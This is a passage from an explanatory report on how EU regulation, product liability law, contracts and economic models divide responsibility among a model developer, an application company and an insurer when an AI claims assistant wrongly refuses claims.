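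Supervision will also depend on who makes the model and the assistant. If one corporate group makes both, the EU's AI Office will generally supervise both. If separate companies make them, the AI Office will supervise the model and national authorities will supervise the assistant. Each authority, like each auditor, may then see only part of a failure that involves both products.

### When fine-tuning makes a new model provider

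The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, including a duty to give documentation to companies that build on them. Fine-tuning can transfer some of these duties to the company that modifies the model. Guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025 set an indicative threshold, under which that company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

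If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. Fine-tuning on past claims might take 10²⁰, 100,000 times less. The application company would therefore not become the provider of the general-purpose model, but it would still be the provider of the assistant.

The threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies from documenting a model they did not train. But it is a poor guide to safety, because a modest amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The developer keeps its duties for the original model, and nobody takes on equivalent model-level duties for the adapted version. If the assistant is also not high-risk, the Act may not require anyone to test what the fine-tuning changed.

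### Product liability and the first cases

The AI Act mainly sets duties for companies to meet before harm occurs, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation afterwards. The directive treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim from the manufacturer or from the maker of a defective component without proving that either was careless. A foundation model could count as a component of the claims assistant. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

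Product liability law suits AI products in some ways. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. A company could not easily defend a faulty assistant by arguing that it worked when it went on sale.

But the directive would probably not help the claimant. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not a purely financial loss such as an unpaid $40,000 claim. If the refusal delayed an operation and the injury became worse, the claimant might have a case, but would have to show that the defect led to the handler's decision and that the resulting delay caused the physical harm.

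Most claimants who are wrongly refused would therefore rely on their insurance policy. The insurer promised to pay valid claims and cannot excuse itself by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Suppliers may be liable too, but the law is less settled. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a claim proceed on the theory that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether the vendor was liable. A claimant might similarly argue that the application company acted as the insurer's agent, but a court could easily distinguish the two cases if the software only made recommendations and the insurer's claims handlers made every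 decision.

In a newer case, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about safety. The case may help define how much care a developer must take, but it is too recent to show how courts will divide responsibility between a developer and the companies that build on its models. The allegation about misleading the public could give developers a reason to check their safety documents more carefully, or to publish less.

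### Who has the evidence and who can pay

The table sets out the claimant's position against each company.

| Company | Duty to the claimant | Evidence it probably holds | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | To pay valid claims under the policy | The claim file, the recommendation and the handler's decision | High |
| Application company | Uncertain, since it has no contract with the claimant | The assistant's instructions, settings, retrieved documents and version | Possibly low |
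| Developer | Uncertain and more remote | The model's change history and test results | Often high |

The insurer has the clearest duty but can explain only part of what happened. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), argue that EU law is getting better at identifying the responsible organization, but that it often lacks the evidence to explain the decision. Companies that connect an AI service to their own systems often log its inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings or later processing that shaped the result.

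For the back injury claim, the insurer's log might contain the claim form and the word "refuse", but no record that the application company had shortened the form before sending it to the model, or that the developer had replaced the model the week before. Without those records, the insurer could not tell whether the fault affected one claimant or 300.

A company that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum could already have deleted them if the claimant challenged the decision nine months later. The AI Act requires financial institutions to keep these logs with the other records that financial law requires, so the insurer may keep its own logs for longer. In a product liability case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, but this doesn't help if no one kept the logs.

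The insurer can reduce this problem in its contract. It could require the application company to record the model version, settings and retrieved documents for every recommendation, keep these records for as long as a claimant can sue, and hand them over within ten days of a complaint. The application company would need a matching promise from the developer for anything it cannot record itself.

### Contracts that shift the loss

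Companies also use contracts to divide the cost of a failure. These contracts often include an indemnity, a promise to cover another company's losses. A supplier that gives one may also cap the total it will pay.

Suppose a developer's model update causes an insurer to wrongly refuse 300 claims of $40,000 each. The insurer must then pay $12 million, but it owed that money anyway and has little basis for recovering it from a supplier. If interest, legal fees and staff time add $5,000 a claim, its additional loss is $1.5 million. If the application company's liability to the insurer is capped at $400,000, and the developer's liability to the application company at $100,000, the insurer bears $1.1 million of that loss, the application company $300,000, and the developer, whose update caused the errors, only $100,000.

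These contracts do not bind the claimant, who signed neither and can still demand payment from the insurer. But they affect how much each company will spend on prevention. A developer that can lose no more than $100,000 has little financial reason to spend $1 million preventing such errors for this customer, although it may fear losing many customers at once.

The insurer's own incentive is worse, because an undetected wrong refusal saves it money. Suppose only one in five wrongly refused claimants complains successfully. Each error then costs the insurer an average of $9,000 (one-fifth of $45,000) instead of the $40,000 it should have paid. Wrong refusals would remain profitable on average unless it had to pay at least an extra $155,000 for every proven error. An honest insurer will still try to prevent errors, and regulators and bad publicity add pressure. But a rule that only makes insurers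 pay what they already owed gives them too little reason to look for errors.

### A model of competition in the supply chain

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) presents an economic model that helps explain how rules for one company affect another. In it, a developer sells fine-tuning and access to its AI model to two competing application companies. The developer first sets its prices. The application companies then decide how much data to use for fine-tuning, which determines the quality of their products. After seeing each other's quality, they set their own prices, and customers choose.

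Demand for company *i*'s product, when *j* is its competitor, is:

dᵢ = 1 − pᵢ − θₚ(pᵢ − pⱼ) + qᵢ + θ_q(qᵢ − qⱼ)

Here p is price and q is quality. The two θ terms measure how readily customers switch to a cheaper or better product. Fine-tuning costs rise with the square of the amount of data for both the application company that prepares the data and the developer that supplies the computing power.

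In this model, more competition on quality always benefits customers, but more competition on price benefits them only if the combined costs of data and computing are high enough. When these costs are low, companies that have to cut prices earn less from each improvement and reduce their fine-tuning so much that customers end up worse off. Government subsidies for computing power, by contrast, are worth their cost only when data and computing are cheap.

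The model covers quality in general, not safety or liability. Still, if insurers could compare the error rates of different claims assistants, application companies would have to compete on those rates, which customers now find hard to see. In the model, such competition raises the developer's profits and lowers the application companies'. Application companies might therefore resist comparable safety reports even if their customers would benefit. Qian and colleagues also assume that customers want quality and respond to it, but the customer here is the insurer, which may not pay more for an assistant that refuses fewer valid claims.

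### When a weak safety rule backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model safety directly. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the fine-tuner or both. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue. The developer brings the AI model to a safety level β₀, and the fine-tuner raises it to β₁. If either company withdraws, both get nothing.

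In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer receives a share δ of the revenue, the two profits are:

- Developer: δβ₁ − β₀²
- Fine-tuner: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

If the two companies split revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because any further increase would cost it more than it earned. The product's safety is therefore 0.5. Suppose the regulator now requires the fine-tuner, but not the developer, to reach 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the developer can now stop spending on safety, knowing that the fine-tuner must make up the difference. The developer's revenue falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.245, while its cost falls from 0.0625 to zero. The fine-tuner is left with almost no profit, but that is still better than withdrawing,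 so it stays and the product's safety drops to 0.49.

The table gives the results of these formulas for several rules, always with an equal split.

| Rule | Safety before fine-tuning | Final safety | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Fine-tuner must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Fine-tuner must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
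| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and fine-tuner 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but lower minimums can reduce safety more. With an equal revenue split, every minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two companies share the revenue and costs have this quadratic form, some weak rule for the fine-tuner backfires. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire.

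The last row shows how regulation can help the companies it restricts. The developer and the fine-tuner would both earn more if each invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so. Once the developer has done its part, the fine-tuner would profit by doing less than it promised. A rule that binds both removes that incentive. A contract might do the same if each company could check the other's work, and an audit could provide that check.

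The result assumes that customers pay for safety, that the developer would have invested in it voluntarily, and that the regulator can measure it and enforce the minimum perfectly. The last assumption is optimistic for AI, since there is no agreed way to measure the safety of a claims assistant. The result also assumes that the fine-tuner can only add safety, but real fine-tuning sometimes removes it. A developer with thousands of customers in many industries is also unlikely to neglect safety because of one rule for insurance software.

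The model is still a good reason to be wary of lenient safety criteria that apply only to application companies. If insurers began requiring a clean report based on a modest test for hidden instructions, and every report carved out the developer, the developer could leave more of that work to its customers.

### Should duty follow the cheapest prevention?

A common principle in the economics of liability places the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. It works well for some failures of the claims assistant. Suppose the application company can spend $60,000 on software that holds every refusal letter until a handler opens the file. Its 300 insurers would each have to spend $2,000 to build the same control, or $600,000 in total, so the duty should fall on the application company.

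The principle is less helpful when several companies can each do part of the work. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, one company alone would spend 1 unit to raise safety from 0 to 1. Two companies that each did half would spend 0.25 apiece, or 0.5 in total. Neither could do the whole job as cheaply alone, because each company's first improvements cost less than its later ones. Resistance to hidden instructions probably fits this pattern, since it requires work on both the original model and the finished assistant.

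The company that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost may also lack information or money. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warns that companies selling directly to customers may not have the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. He recommends ways to report problems up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix them. An application company with $2 million in assets cannot pay $50 million in damages, so liability far beyond its assets gives it little extra reason to be careful. Requiring it to carry liability insurance would help, particularly if the premium depended on its test results.

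A sensible division of liability for the claims assistant would make the insurer answer to the claimant in every case, so the claimant never has to work out which company caused the error. The insurer could recover its additional costs from whichever supplier failed to operate a control it had agreed to. This requires records that identify the failure and liability caps high enough to matter to the supplier.

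### Open and general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models can object that upstream liability would make them responsible for uses they neither chose nor knew about. The objection is particularly strong for open models, because a developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from an insurer's use of them and cannot recall the copies. If it faced unlimited claims, it might stop publishing weights, or ban uses such as insurance in its licence. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a minimum for the developer alone reduces its profit from 0.188 to 0.125, although the companies might then change how they share the revenue.

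Blycha and colleagues raise the related concern that liability without fault could discourage companies from deploying AI agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They cite this concern to support their own proposed registration system, but uncertainty about losses is an obstacle to insurance whichever remedy is adopted.

The objection is much weaker against narrower duties. A developer can disclose known failures, keep a record of versions and warn customers about a serious flaw without guaranteeing every product that others build on its model. Article 25 broadly takes this approach by requiring suppliers of open general-purpose models to agree on information and help. The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity, but a company that builds a commercial product on such software can still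 be liable for the product.

Exempting developers completely would leave the cost of accidents with application companies, insurers and claimants, some of whom have no means of finding the fault. A reasonable compromise would make a developer liable for defects that were present when the model left its control and that it knew about or should have found. The application company would be liable for problems that its fine-tuning introduced. Disputes would then often depend on whether the original model had the same fault, which someone could test if the developer had kept a copy of that version.

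### A clean report as a defence

A clean audit report would not by itself protect any of these companies. Under the AI Act, only compliance with the EU's harmonised standards creates a presumption that a system meets the corresponding requirements, and a SOC 2 report does not assess compliance with those standards. In a product liability case, a court would ask whether the product was defective, and the application company could have operated every control perfectly and still sold a defective assistant.

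The report is more useful when a claimant alleges carelessness. Blycha and colleagues, drawing largely on Australian and English cases, describe how courts weigh the burden of an available precaution against the seriousness of the harm. The application company could use the report to show that it had tested each version and that an independent auditor had checked the tests. This evidence would be strongest if the auditor had examined the control that failed. It would help little if the error came from the developer's model and the report had carved the developer out.

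The report could also help the claimant. Its list of deviations may show that the application company knew its tests were missing unusual descriptions of injuries. Its list of customer controls may show that the insurer knew an experienced handler had to read each file before confirming a refusal. If the insurer then gave its handlers two minutes per file, a clean opinion on the application company's controls would not excuse the insurer.
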